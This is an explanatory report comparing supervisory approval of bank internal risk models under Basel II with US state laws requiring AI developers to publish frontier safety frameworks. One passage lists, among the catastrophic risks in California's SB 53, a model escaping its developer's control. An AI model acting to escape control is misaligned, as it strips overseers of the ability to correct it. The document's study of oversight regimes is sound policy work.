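# Supervisory approval of bank internal models compared with AI laws that require published safety frameworks

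## Two ways to rely on a firm's own account of its risks

A bank's internal model is its own method for measuring the risks it runs. Under Basel II, an international standard that bank regulators agreed in the mid-2000s, a bank could use internal models to calculate how much capital it had to hold, provided its supervisor had first checked them against published minimum requirements and given permission. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems also measure their own risks. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require the largest of these companies to publish a description of how they do so and follow it, but no official approves the description. In both cases the public relies on a firm's account of its own risks. The regimes differ in who checks that account and in what the firm cannot do until the check is finished.

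### Bank capital and the supervisor

A bank funds most of its loans with money borrowed from depositors and bond investors. The rest is capital, which comes chiefly from shareholders and absorbs losses first. A bank with €8 of capital behind €100 of loans can lose €5 and still repay every depositor. If it loses €10, someone other than the shareholders has to bear the last €2. Shareholders tend to prefer less capital because the same profit on a smaller stake is a higher return, so regulators set a minimum.

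A bank's minimum capital depends on what it owns. Every asset has a risk weight, a percentage that is higher for riskier assets. The bank multiplies each asset by its weight, adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, and must hold capital of at least 8% of that total. Basel II offered two ways to determine the weights for loans. Under the standardised approach, regulators supply them. *The First Pillar*, the part of the Basel Committee's Basel II text on minimum capital, gives a loan to a company without a credit rating a weight of 100% and an ordinary home mortgage a weight of 35%. A bank therefore needs €8 million of capital for €100 million of loans to unrated companies, and €2.8 million for the same amount of mortgages. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, the bank itself estimates how likely each borrower is to default within a year and enters the estimate into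 a formula set by regulators.

Suppose the formula gives those company loans a weight of 50%. Basel II multiplied IRB results by about 1.06 to keep total capital in the banking system roughly unchanged, so the weight becomes 53% and the requirement €4.24 million. The bank has freed €3.76 million without changing a single loan. If its estimates are sound, the system is working as it should, since the flat weight required too much capital for safe borrowers. If the bank has understated its risks, its creditors have lost nearly half the capital that protected them, while its reported capital ratio looks just as healthy as before. The saving was deliberate. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2006), the full Basel II text, states that one aim was to give banks incentives to adopt the more advanced approaches.

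In 1975, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which wrote these rules. Its members are central banks and authorities that supervise banks directly. Under the committee's *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force, but members commit to writing its standards into their own law and may go beyond them. "Basel II required" is therefore shorthand for a duty that came from the law of a bank's own jurisdiction. The permission came from the bank's own supervisor, the public authority (often the central bank) that oversees the bank from year to year and can inspect its books.

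### Why ask the firm at all

Banks can also game the alternative, a single set of weights that regulators write and apply to everyone. The first Basel accord, of 1988, used a few coarse weights, and by the late 1990s large banks had become good at exploiting them. For instance, they packaged loans and sold claims on them in ways that cut the capital requirement but left most of the risk with the bank.

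A bank also knows more about its risks than its regulator does. It holds its customers' repayment records and, as Leitner and Yilmaz (2017) point out in *Regulating a Model*, it needs good models for its own investment decisions whether or not a regulator ever sees them. McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick (2014), in a Yale case study on internal risk models, warn that a bank has less reason to invest in its own risk management if the official requirement ignores it. One way to address this was to let the bank's model count towards the requirement, which regulators did first for trading risk in 1996 and later for loans under Basel II.

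The gap in knowledge is probably wider for AI. The developer has the model, its training records and unreleased test results. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international expert review, lists developers' proprietary control over key information among the obstacles to managing risk.

The banking and AI rules both follow an older approach, which requires firms to plan for a public goal but lets them choose the means. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* and studied how it worked in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. They concluded that it ties the state to the firm much more closely than ordinary regulation does. Officials have to step in at several stages of production, and nobody can say exactly what "good management" is. If Coglianese and Lazer are right,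 a law that requires a plan but gives officials little to do until something goes wrong leaves out much of what makes the approach work.

Any such scheme is weak because the firm with the best information also gains from reporting low risk. Leitner and Yilmaz show that false reporting is not the only problem. In their example, a bank can put $1 into a project that pays back either $2 or nothing, and there are four equally likely states of the world. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the project loses $0.80 on average in the worst state, loses $0.20 in each of two middle states and earns $0.60 in the best one, so a regulator would want it to go ahead only in the best state. The shareholders would also want it to go ahead in one of the middle states, where the bank's other assets are worth little. If the project failed in that state, the bank's lenders would bear most of the loss, so the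 shareholders can expect to gain $0.22.

The bank can build a precise model, which identifies the state, or a crude one, which shows only whether the state is the worst. If the regulator sees every model the bank builds, the bank builds only the crude one. Whenever that model rules out the worst state, the project looks barely worth doing on average, so the regulator allows it, and the bank invests in three states out of four. If the regulator sees only what the bank chooses to show, the bank builds both models, shows the crude one and privately uses the precise one to avoid investing in the middle state in which its shareholders would lose. Limiting what the regulator sees therefore doubles the expected value to society, from 0.05 to 0.10. This result is fragile. If the bank's debt is $0.80 instead of $1, the bank builds the precise model even under full scrutiny, so the regulator should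 look at every model.

An example with four imaginary states cannot show how closely a supervisor should watch a bank. But scrutiny affects what a firm bothers to find out, and this mechanism is general. It would apply to an AI developer that must disclose the results of any dangerous-capability test it runs but may choose which tests to run. One remedy is to prescribe the measurements as well as inspect them, and Basel II's minimum requirements did much of this.

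### Frontier developers and their frameworks

The AI industry calls the most capable models of the day "frontier" models. California's law, SB 53, sets numerical thresholds for the companies that develop them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. Large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how the company identifies, limits and governs catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people or to $1 billion of damage, gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escapes its developer's control.

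Companies were writing safety frameworks before any law required them to. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with one, more than double the number at the start of the year. These frameworks set out the tests and protective measures that a developer intends to apply as its models grow more capable. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades the companies. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have fuller frameworks than before, but that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or clarity about who in the company decides.

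A bank's default estimate is a number that goes into a public formula and can eventually be compared with how many borrowers default. A safety framework is largely a description of procedures and intentions, and it has no counterpart to the 8% minimum capital requirement.

### Four grades of official involvement

Regimes that rely on a firm's own account can be ranked by how far officials involve themselves in it.

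| Grade | What happens to the firm's account | What officials can do about its content |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The firm makes it public | Nothing in advance; they may penalise a firm that fails to publish or breaks its own rules |
| Outside audit | Someone independent of the firm checks it | Nothing directly, unless they also receive the audit and have powers of their own |
| Supervisory review | A public authority examines it | Order the firm to change it, or to change what it does |
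| Permission before use | The firm submits it and waits | Refuse |

The state laws on frontier frameworks are at or near the first grade. In California, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaks the law, but has no say over the quality of the developer's framework.

California's SB 1047 would have required annual audits by independent assessors, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and the later SB 53 passed without that requirement. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that included independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the arrangement as self-regulatory. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model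 safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledge is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish. The value of an audit depends largely on the auditor's access and independence, and a hiring deadline guarantees neither.

In banking, the template for supervisory review is the second pillar of Basel II. Banks assess how much capital they need, and supervisors review the assessment and can require them to hold more. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI are also at this level, because developers send their frameworks to a regulator that can intervene.

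Banks needed permission before they could use IRB, which the Basel Committee made "subject to the explicit approval of the bank's supervisor". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI in the US Congress. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The other two, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, would let the government block a dangerous one. If the agency in charge is slow or short of staff, an approval rule holds up a model's release until the agency acts, whereas a bare power to block lets the developer go ahead unless the agency steps in.

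More than one grade can apply at once. A bank with permission to use IRB still had to publish information about its risks and go through supervisory review. The grade in practice can also differ from the grade on paper. A 2026 order by President Trump created a 30-day window in which companies may give national security agencies early access to their models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stressed that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. By October, Conner (2026) was nonetheless calling the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Outsiders have had trouble judging this because officials finalised the testing framework in August without publishing it, according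 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### What an approval would permit

Permission before use sounds like one thing, but a bank supervisor and an AI regulator would be permitting very different acts.

A bank supervisor approves a method of calculation. If it refuses a bank's application to use IRB, the bank keeps making the same loans to the same customers and calculates its capital under the standardised approach. Its capital requirement is then higher, by €3.76 million in the invented example above. The effects of a mistaken approval are also limited, at least at first. Basel II set a floor under the requirement in the early years, which for banks on the simpler version of IRB began at 95% of the amount under the 1988 rules and fell to 80%. The Basel Committee noted that national authorities could also impose a separate limit that did not depend on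 the models, such as a cap on how far a bank may fund itself with debt.

Pre-release approval of an AI model would decide whether the product reaches users at all. The developer could presumably go on selling its older models, but it would have no equivalent of the banks' standardised approach for the refused one. Delay would hold up revenue from the new model, perhaps while a competitor's was already on the market, and the regulator would feel that pressure in a way that a bank supervisor reviewing IRB applications need not. A mistaken approval would also be harder to undo. A supervisor who loses faith in a bank's model can tell the bank to hold more capital. An AI regulator can order a released model off the market, but that won't reverse the harm already done, and copies will remain in use if the developer has let people download the model.

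This difference may explain some of the leverage that bank supervisors had. Banks wanted permission to use their own models but could operate without it, so a supervisor could withhold it until the bank had paid for improvements. An AI regulator that withheld permission would be delaying a company's main product.

Using bank model approval as a pattern for AI raises two questions. The first is which of its safeguards would still work if a supervisor were approving an AI model or a developer's framework instead of a capital calculation. The second is how many skilled staff, how much access to the developer and how much money a supervisor would need for its approval to be worth having.

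## Credit-risk models under Basel II: what a bank had to show before use

Suppose a bank headquartered in one EU country, with a subsidiary in another, wanted to use IRB for its company loans from January 2011. It already graded its business customers by how likely they were to default, and it wanted those grades to determine its capital requirement. It had to start preparing at least three years earlier, because the Basel Committee required a track record as well as a well-built model. The supervisor's expectations for that record depended on how the bank's estimates would affect its capital requirement.

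### From an estimate to a capital requirement

Some borrowers default every year. A bank covers the average loss through the interest it charges and the money it sets aside for bad loans, and it needs capital for the years that turn out much worse. As the Basel Committee explained in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the IRB formula estimates the loss on a loan in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. It then subtracts the average loss, and the rest is the capital requirement. For a loan to a large company that is not in default, the requirement K, as a share of the amount owed, is:

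K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

| Term | Meaning | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| PD | Chance that the borrower defaults within a year | The bank, but never below 0.03% for a company |
| LGD (loss given default) | Share of the amount owed that the bank loses if the borrower defaults | Regulators in the simpler "foundation" version of IRB; the bank in the "advanced" version |
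| M (maturity) | Effective remaining life of the loan in years | Normally fixed at 2.5 in the foundation version; the bank calculates it in the advanced one |
| R (correlation) | How closely the borrower's fortunes follow the general economy | Regulators |
| 0.999 | Confidence level: how bad a year the capital must cover | Regulators |
| b | How strongly the loan's maturity affects its risk | Regulators |
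| N and G | The standard normal distribution function (the bell curve) and its inverse | Standard mathematics |

Two further formulas give R and b:

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

The formula assumes that a company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. Changes in the value of those assets follow a bell curve, and G(PD) is the point on the curve below which the company defaults. The formula then assumes a one-in-a-thousand bad state of the economy. R determines how strongly that state affects the company, and N gives the company's chance of default in it. Multiplying that chance by LGD gives the loss in the bad year, and subtracting PD × LGD removes the average loss. The last term adds capital for loans of more than a year, since a borrower with longer to repay has more time to get into trouble.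 To get risk-weighted assets, the bank multiplies K by the amount owed and by 12.5, the inverse of 8%.

Suppose a bank lends €100 million to a large company, with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. If the bank puts the PD at 1%, R is 19.3% and the chance of default in the bad year is 14%. The expected loss in that year is then 6.31% of the loan. Subtracting the ordinary average loss of 0.45% leaves 5.86%, which the maturity adjustment raises to 7.39%. The bank therefore needs €7.39 million of capital, equivalent to a risk weight of 92.32%. If it puts the PD at 0.5% instead, the chance of default in the bad year falls to 9.8%, the risk weight to 69.61% and the capital to €5.57 million. Both risk weights match those in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights*, an annex to the 2006 text.

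Basel II's multiplier of 1.06 raises the two requirements to €7.83 million and €5.90 million, compared with €8 million under the standardised approach. Using IRB therefore reduces the capital requirement on this loan by only €0.17 million if the bank estimates the PD at 1%, but by €2.1 million if it estimates 0.5%.

The bank's own records may not be enough to tell which estimate is right. Among 200 similar borrowers with a true PD of 1%, two should default in an average year, but even if defaults were independent, there would be a 40% chance of seeing one or none. A bank that saw one default would find a PD of 0.5% plausible. Over five years, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing five defaults or fewer, with five being the number expected at a PD of 0.5%. In practice, defaults cluster in recessions, so a run of good years can be even more misleading.

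A bank can therefore arrive at the lower number without lying, by picking the data period or statistical method that happens to produce it. Each choice may look reasonable on its own. The supervisor has to guard against such choices at least as much as against fraud, which is probably why so many of the minimum requirements concern data and procedure.

Other inputs can drift in the same way. Capital is proportional to LGD, so a bank on the advanced version that halves its LGD estimate also halves its requirement. Basel II also gave smaller companies lower risk weights, on the assumption that they depend less on the general economy. At a PD of 1%, the risk weight is 92.32% for a borrower with annual sales of €50 million and 72.40% for one with €5 million. A supervisor therefore also has to check which borrowers the bank counts as small.

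### What regulators kept for themselves

Even when a bank had permission to use IRB, regulators decided how much capital a given level of risk required. They wrote the formula and fixed the confidence level at 99.9%, meaning a bank should lose more than its capital about once in a thousand years. The Basel Committee acknowledged that this level might seem high, but said it was chosen partly to allow for errors in banks' own estimates. The formula therefore included some margin for bad models before supervisors reviewed any.

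Regulators also set the correlations, and based those for company loans on data from supervisors in the Group of Ten countries. They defined default, which normally meant that a payment was more than 90 days late or the bank judged that the borrower was unlikely to pay in full. Without a common definition, a bank could have lowered its PDs by being slow to declare borrowers in default. In the foundation version, regulators fixed the LGD of an ordinary unsecured company loan at 45%, or 75% if other creditors had to be repaid first.

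The 0.03% floor on PD served a similar purpose for the safest borrowers. A bank may have lent to excellent companies for decades without a default, and its data would then be consistent with almost any small PD. At the floor, the €100 million loan still has a risk weight of 14.44% and needs €1.16 million of capital before the multiplier. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/48/EC* (2006), which put Basel II into EU law, set the same floor for loans to companies and banks.

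The fixed formula also does not account for concentrated lending. The capital required for a loan depends only on that loan, so a bank that lends entirely to property developers gets the same result as one that spreads identical risks over many industries. The Basel Committee chose this design partly because a calculation covering the whole portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. It expected banks to deal with concentration under the second pillar, supervisory review. Even perfect PD estimates would not correct the error in the formula, and neither did approval of the bank's model.

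### Building the record

The bank in the example was applying for the foundation version, so PD was the main thing it had to estimate. The Basel Committee set minimum requirements for the whole system that supported that estimate, including the data, the computer systems and the people who assigned the grades. It described many of these requirements as objectives and said it did not intend to dictate operational detail. A supervisor therefore had to judge whether grades distinguished risk in a "meaningful" way and whether estimates were "reasonably accurate".

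The bank needed at least seven grades for borrowers that had not defaulted and one for those that had. If it put a large share of its borrowers into one grade, it had to show convincing evidence that they were about equally risky. It had to write down its grading criteria clearly enough that an auditor or supervisor could reach the same grade from the loan file. It had to regrade every company at least once a year, and more often if the company was in difficulty.

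Someone who did not stand to benefit from a loan had to set or approve its grade. Staff could override a statistical model's result, since no model uses all the relevant information, but the bank had to name who could approve overrides and track separately how those loans performed. The records would show whether overrides mostly improved grades and whether those loans then did badly.

The burden was on the bank to satisfy its supervisor that a statistical model predicted defaults well and would not distort the capital requirement. The bank had to show that the data behind the model resembled its actual borrowers, test the model on data from other periods and other borrowers, and state the circumstances in which the model did not work. The same requirements applied to a model bought from an outside company. Even if the vendor treated its method as a trade secret, the bank and the vendor still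 had to satisfy the supervisor.

Estimates of the probability of default (PD) had to reflect long-run average default rates and use at least five years of data from at least one source. If a longer relevant record existed, the bank had to use it. It could add other banks' data to its own or match its grades to those of a rating agency, provided it could show that the borrowers and criteria were comparable. Estimates of loss given default (LGD) for company loans, which only the advanced version needed, required at least seven years of data. The bank also had to add a margin of caution to its estimates, and the margin had to be larger where the data were poorer. This gave it a reason to collect better data, because a larger margin raised the capital it had to hold.

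A bank starting in January 2011 with five years of data would have had figures from 2006 to 2010, including the financial crisis. For the first three years of Basel II, however, the Basel Committee let national supervisors accept less data from IRB banks, starting at two years and rising by one each year. A bank that began at the end of 2006 could have relied on 2005 and 2006, both good years for lenders in much of the world. Supervisors could also relax the rule on prior use, so the requirements were loosest when supervisors had the least experience applying them.

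### Who checked the model inside the bank

The board of directors, or a board committee, and senior management had to approve all material aspects of the rating system. Directors needed only a general understanding of how the system worked, but they had to understand its reports in detail. A credit risk control unit, which had to be independent of the staff who made the loans, designed or selected the models and monitored their performance.

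This arrangement kept models away from people with sales targets, but it did less to separate the people who built a model from those who checked it. The same unit helped develop models and validate them, which meant checking their design, data and results. Internal audit, or an equally independent function, provided a more independent check and had to review the rating system at least once a year. The Basel Committee let national supervisors decide whether to require an external audit as well.

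At least once a year, the bank had to compare the defaults in each grade with its PD estimates and show that the results were within the expected range. Supervisors backtest trading models against daily results, but a one-year default forecast yields one result a year, so a weak credit model can go unnoticed for much longer. The bank also had to set its own thresholds for how large a gap between forecast and outcome would cast doubt on the estimate. If defaults stayed above the forecast, it had to raise its PD estimates.

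The bank also had to test how its capital requirement would change in worse economic conditions. The scenario did not have to be extreme, and the Basel Committee gave the example of two consecutive quarters without economic growth. The bank chose the test, which had to be reasonably conservative, and the supervisor could review that choice.

### The use test and three years' prior use

The use test required a bank's grades and default estimates to play an essential part in its loan approval, risk management, internal capital allocation and corporate governance. A rating system that existed only to satisfy the supervisor did not qualify, so a bank was not supposed to show the supervisor one model and use another for its own decisions, as the bank in Leitner and Yilmaz's example does.

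Requiring banks to use the same estimates in their own lending also gave them a financial reason not to understate risk. If a bank underestimated its business customers' probabilities of default and used those figures to set interest rates, it would charge risky borrowers too little and lose money on them. The shareholders who gained from a lower capital requirement would then bear some of the losses.

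The test had limits, though. The Basel Committee accepted that a bank would not always use identical estimates for capital and for business. To price a five-year loan, for instance, a bank may need the chance of default over all five years. It could use different estimates if it documented them and persuaded its supervisor that they were reasonable, but the supervisor would have to know the business well to tell whether the bank's reasons were sound or just convenient. The test also did little about a bank that was sincerely too optimistic, since that bank would use the same bad estimates for both purposes.

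The bank also had to show that it had used a rating system broadly in line with the minimum requirements for at least three years before it qualified. A bank that wanted to start in January 2011 had to have been using such a system since January 2008. Improving the system in the meantime did not restart the three years, so a bank did not have to leave a known fault uncorrected to protect its application date. When the supervisor reviewed the application, it could compare three years of grades with what had happened to the borrowers and ask whether managers had acted on the grades.

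### The application and the decision

An EU banking group submitted a single application, covering the parent and its subsidiaries, to the authority that supervised the whole group. Under common guidelines that European supervisors issued in 2006, the application should contain a formal request, documentation of the rating systems and the controls over them, a plan for introducing IRB across the group, and a self-assessment. In the self-assessment, the bank compared its practice with the minimum requirements and identified where it fell short. This saved the supervisor work and also tested the bank, because an inspector who found serious faults that the bank had missed would have reason to doubt its other checks.

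The Basel Committee left each supervisor to develop its own detailed review procedures. Much of what the Committee required was hard to judge from documents alone. Inspectors at the bank could choose loan files and try to reproduce the grades, ask lending staff what they did when they disagreed with a model, and trace a default from the customer's account to the data used for the bank's estimates. They could also read committee minutes to see whether managers discussed the rating reports or merely received them.

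Under Article 129 of the EU directive, the authorities responsible for the group and its subsidiaries had to do everything in their power to agree on a decision within six months. If they failed, the group's main supervisor decided alone, taking the other authorities' views into account and giving full written reasons. This stopped any one authority from blocking an application indefinitely, but an authority could have to accept a model it distrusted for a subsidiary in its own country.

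The six months ran only from receipt of a complete application, so earlier discussions and time spent correcting an inadequate file did not count. The deadline protected a well-prepared bank from a slow decision, but it is a poor guide to how long approval took from the first meeting to the last.

The authorities could grant the application, refuse it, or grant it subject to terms and conditions. Conditions let a supervisor approve an application that had a repairable fault. For example, the supervisor might require larger margins of caution until the bank had more data, or set a deadline for fixing a weak control. How well a condition worked depended on the supervisor's follow-up, so conditional approval meant more work for the supervisor.

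### Roll-out, changes and withdrawal

A bank with permission to use IRB could not limit it to loans where it lowered the capital requirement. If the PD of the €100 million loan were 2%, its IRB risk weight would be 114.86%, more than the standardised 100%. A bank free to choose would have used IRB for its safer borrowers and the standardised approach for its riskier ones, and its total requirement would have been too low even if every estimate was accurate.

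The Basel Committee expected a bank that adopted the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach for part of its business to extend it across the whole group. The bank could do so in stages, under a plan agreed with its supervisor, but it had to include every loan of a given class within a business unit at the same time. Only small and low-risk parts of the business could stay outside permanently. Supervisors also had to watch for sales and guarantees between parts of the group that moved risk to wherever the capital charge was lowest. A bank could voluntarily return to the standardised approach only with its supervisor's approval and in extraordinary circumstances, such as the sale of much of its lending business.

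Approving a model achieves less if the bank can then change it freely, and the 2006 Basel text was fairly weak on this point. A bank had to document major changes and its reasons for them, and keep the records for supervisors, but the Basel Committee set no general rule requiring approval before a change.

The European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013 goes further and requires a bank to get permission for material changes to a rating system. A supplementary regulation of 2014 counted a change as material if it reduced the group's total risk-weighted assets for credit risk by at least 1.5%, or those of the loans covered by the rating system by at least 15%. These numerical tests applied only to reductions, which benefit the bank. Some kinds of change counted as material whatever their effect. For changes that were not material, the bank only had to notify its supervisor.

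The United States relied on notification. Under the capital rule published in the Federal Register (2013), a bank must tell its supervisor when a change would materially alter its risk-weighted assets for a type of exposure, or when it significantly changes its modelling assumptions. This lets a bank correct a fault quickly, but the supervisor may be reviewing a model already in use. Under the European rule, the supervisor can stop a harmful change in advance, but a flawed model stays in use while the bank waits for permission to replace it.

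The minimum requirements continued to apply after approval. A bank that no longer met them had to either show that the failure did not materially affect its risk or submit a plan to meet them again for its supervisor's approval. In the meantime, the supervisor would consider requiring more capital. If the bank produced no acceptable plan or failed to carry one out, the supervisor would reconsider whether it could use IRB. US supervisors could order a bank to return to the general capital rules or modify its IRB calculation.

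Supervisors could threaten to withdraw a large bank's model approval entirely, but they probably preferred not to do so, because it could sharply raise the capital requirement when the bank was already in trouble. They could more readily impose an additional capital charge, since they could match it to the fault and remove it after the repair.

### The American parallel run

Basel II included a trial in which banks calculated their capital under the new approach while the 1988 rules still applied. The planned trial lasted a year for the foundation version. Banks that moved directly to the advanced version had an additional year of parallel calculations or studies of the likely effects.

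The US regime differed from Europe's. Proposed supervisory guidance in the Federal Register (2007) described a framework that would require some banks to use IRB and permit others to do so. The United States adopted only the advanced version of IRB. The requirement applied to large, internationally active groups, generally those with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. Because these banks had to apply, US supervisors could not use permission as a reward in quite the way European supervisors could.

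Each bank first had to adopt a plan that included a self-assessment and a description of the gaps it still had to close. It then had to complete a satisfactory parallel run of at least four consecutive quarters, during which it reported its capital ratios under both sets of rules and had to satisfy its supervisor that it met the qualification requirements. If the supervisor still found the data or controls inadequate after a year, the bank did not qualify.

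The process took much longer than a year. In June 2006, Eubanks told Congress in *The Basel Accords* (2006) that it was still unclear how US regulators would implement the standards, although the European Union was already doing so. The US rule took effect in April 2008. In February 2014, the Federal Reserve announced in *Agencies permit certain banking organizations to begin using advanced approaches framework* (2014) that the first eight groups had completed their parallel runs. These groups, which included JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, were to begin using the results in the second quarter of that year.

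That was almost six years after the rule took effect. Banks did not have to start the parallel run immediately, and some began only in 2010, so theirs lasted about four years. Wells Fargo took longer still. FindKnowDo's *FRB and OCC Permit Wells Fargo to Use Advanced Approaches Framework* gives the second quarter of 2015 as the bank's starting date for the framework.

It is hard to say how much of the delay came from weak models, because the financial crisis intervened and regulators were rewriting the capital rules at the same time. The parallel runs also exposed faults in the rule as well as in the banks' work. The three federal bank regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC) corrected and clarified parts of the rule in *Regulatory Capital Rules*.

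By the time the first banks finished, they had less to gain from doing so. Under the rules of July 2013, they had to meet the minimum capital ratios under both the advanced approaches and the generally applicable framework, so the stricter result applied. A bank's model could raise its requirement above the general minimum but could not lower it below that. This protected strongly against models that underestimated risk, but it also removed most of the intended reward for building a better one. The US capital rules were under revision again in 2026, when Barnum (2026) submitted JPMorgan Chase's comments on a new proposal.

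### Models that never needed permission

Banks also use many models outside the capital calculation to set prices, detect fraud, value assets and forecast how many customers will repay early. They don't need a supervisor's permission to use these models, even though a serious error in one can cost a bank a great deal of money.

In the United States, supervisors dealt with these models through guidance on model risk, meaning the harm that can come from a faulty model or from misusing a sound one. The main document was SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It called for banks to keep an inventory of their models, validate them and subject them to "effective challenge" by people with the knowledge, independence and standing to get changes made. The guidance also covered models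 used for capital requirements, but most other models were subject only to the guidance.

A new letter, SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. In the attached *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation kept the idea of effective challenge but gave banks more room to decide how much checking a model needs. A model warrants more scrutiny if it affects large portfolios or helps a bank meet regulatory requirements. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the changes as promoting greater flexibility.

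SR 26-2 differs most clearly from IRB in what happens before a model's first use. Under SR 26-2, validation generally comes first, but a bank with an urgent business need may decide for itself to use a model before validation is complete. In that case, good practice is to tell the people concerned about the model's limits and perhaps restrict its use or monitor it more closely. An IRB applicant had to wait for its supervisor's approval, even if it urgently wanted the lower capital requirement.

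SR 26-2 also sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The formal requirements are weaker than those for a large AI developer in California, which can face a penalty for breaking its own published framework. But bank supervisors can inspect a bank's models and records as part of their ordinary work, so they may find problems that an outsider reading a published document would miss.

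The agencies left generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) out of SR 26-2, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. The guidance does cover other AI models. Banks are to use their own risk management and governance to decide what controls the excluded systems need. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

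## Trading-risk models: testing after approval and the JPMorgan loss of 2012

A bank can check a forecast of tomorrow's trading losses within a day, but it must wait a year to check a default forecast. In 1996, bank regulators first let banks use their own models to calculate capital requirements, starting with trading risk. Because trading forecasts could be checked so quickly, regulators made the capital requirement depend partly on how the model performed after approval. The JPMorgan Chase case shows what such a test can miss when a bank replaces the model in the middle of a losing trade.

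### Value at risk

Banks trade bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). The Basel Committee's *An Internal Model-Based Approach to Market Risk Capital Requirements* (1995) defines market risk as the risk of losses from movements in market prices. Many large banks already measured it daily with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a set of positions should exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% confidence is €10 million, it expects to lose more than €10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. VaR doesn't measure how much more, so a bank that loses €11 million on its bad days can report the same figure as one that loses €500 million.

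The 1996 rules let banks choose their own statistical method, but regulators set how cautious the estimate had to be. Banks had to calculate value at risk (VaR) as the loss over ten days at 99% confidence, using at least a year of price history. They had to hold capital equal to the larger of the previous day's VaR and the average VaR of the past 60 trading days multiplied by at least three. The multiplier added a margin for risks that could not be seen in a year of past prices.

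For a bank with a one-day VaR of €10 million, a common shortcut is to multiply by the square root of ten, which gives a ten-day VaR of €31.6 million. If VaR has been steady, the bank needs between about €95 million of capital (a multiplier of three) and €126 million (a multiplier of four), depending on its backtest results.

### Counting exceptions

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) set out the test. Each day, the bank records its one-day VaR at 99% confidence and compares it with the next trading day's result. A loss larger than the VaR counts as an exception. Every quarter, the bank counts the exceptions over the latest twelve months, or about 250 trading days. A sound model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions over that period.

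The test uses one-day forecasts, although the capital charge covers ten days, because a trading portfolio can change completely in ten days. Even a one-day forecast assumes that the bank keeps its closing positions, but traders buy and sell during the next day, and customer fees can hide a loss that the model should have predicted. The Committee therefore urged banks to compare the forecasts with both the actual result and the hypothetical result of leaving the positions unchanged.

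The number of exceptions puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone. The Committee calculated how often a sound model, whose forecasts cover 99% of days, would reach each count by chance, and how often two faulty models, covering 98% and 97% of days, would stay below it.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Sound model has at least this many | 98% model has fewer | 97% model has fewer |
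|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | – | – | – |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% | 61.6% | 23.7% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% | 86.9% | 52.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 93.4% | 66.3% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

A sound model therefore has a 10.8% chance of falling in the yellow zone or worse in a given year, while the 98% model has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. Moving the boundary would reduce one error only by increasing the other. If the yellow zone began at seven exceptions, sound models would almost never reach it, but more than a third of the 97% models would stay in the green zone.

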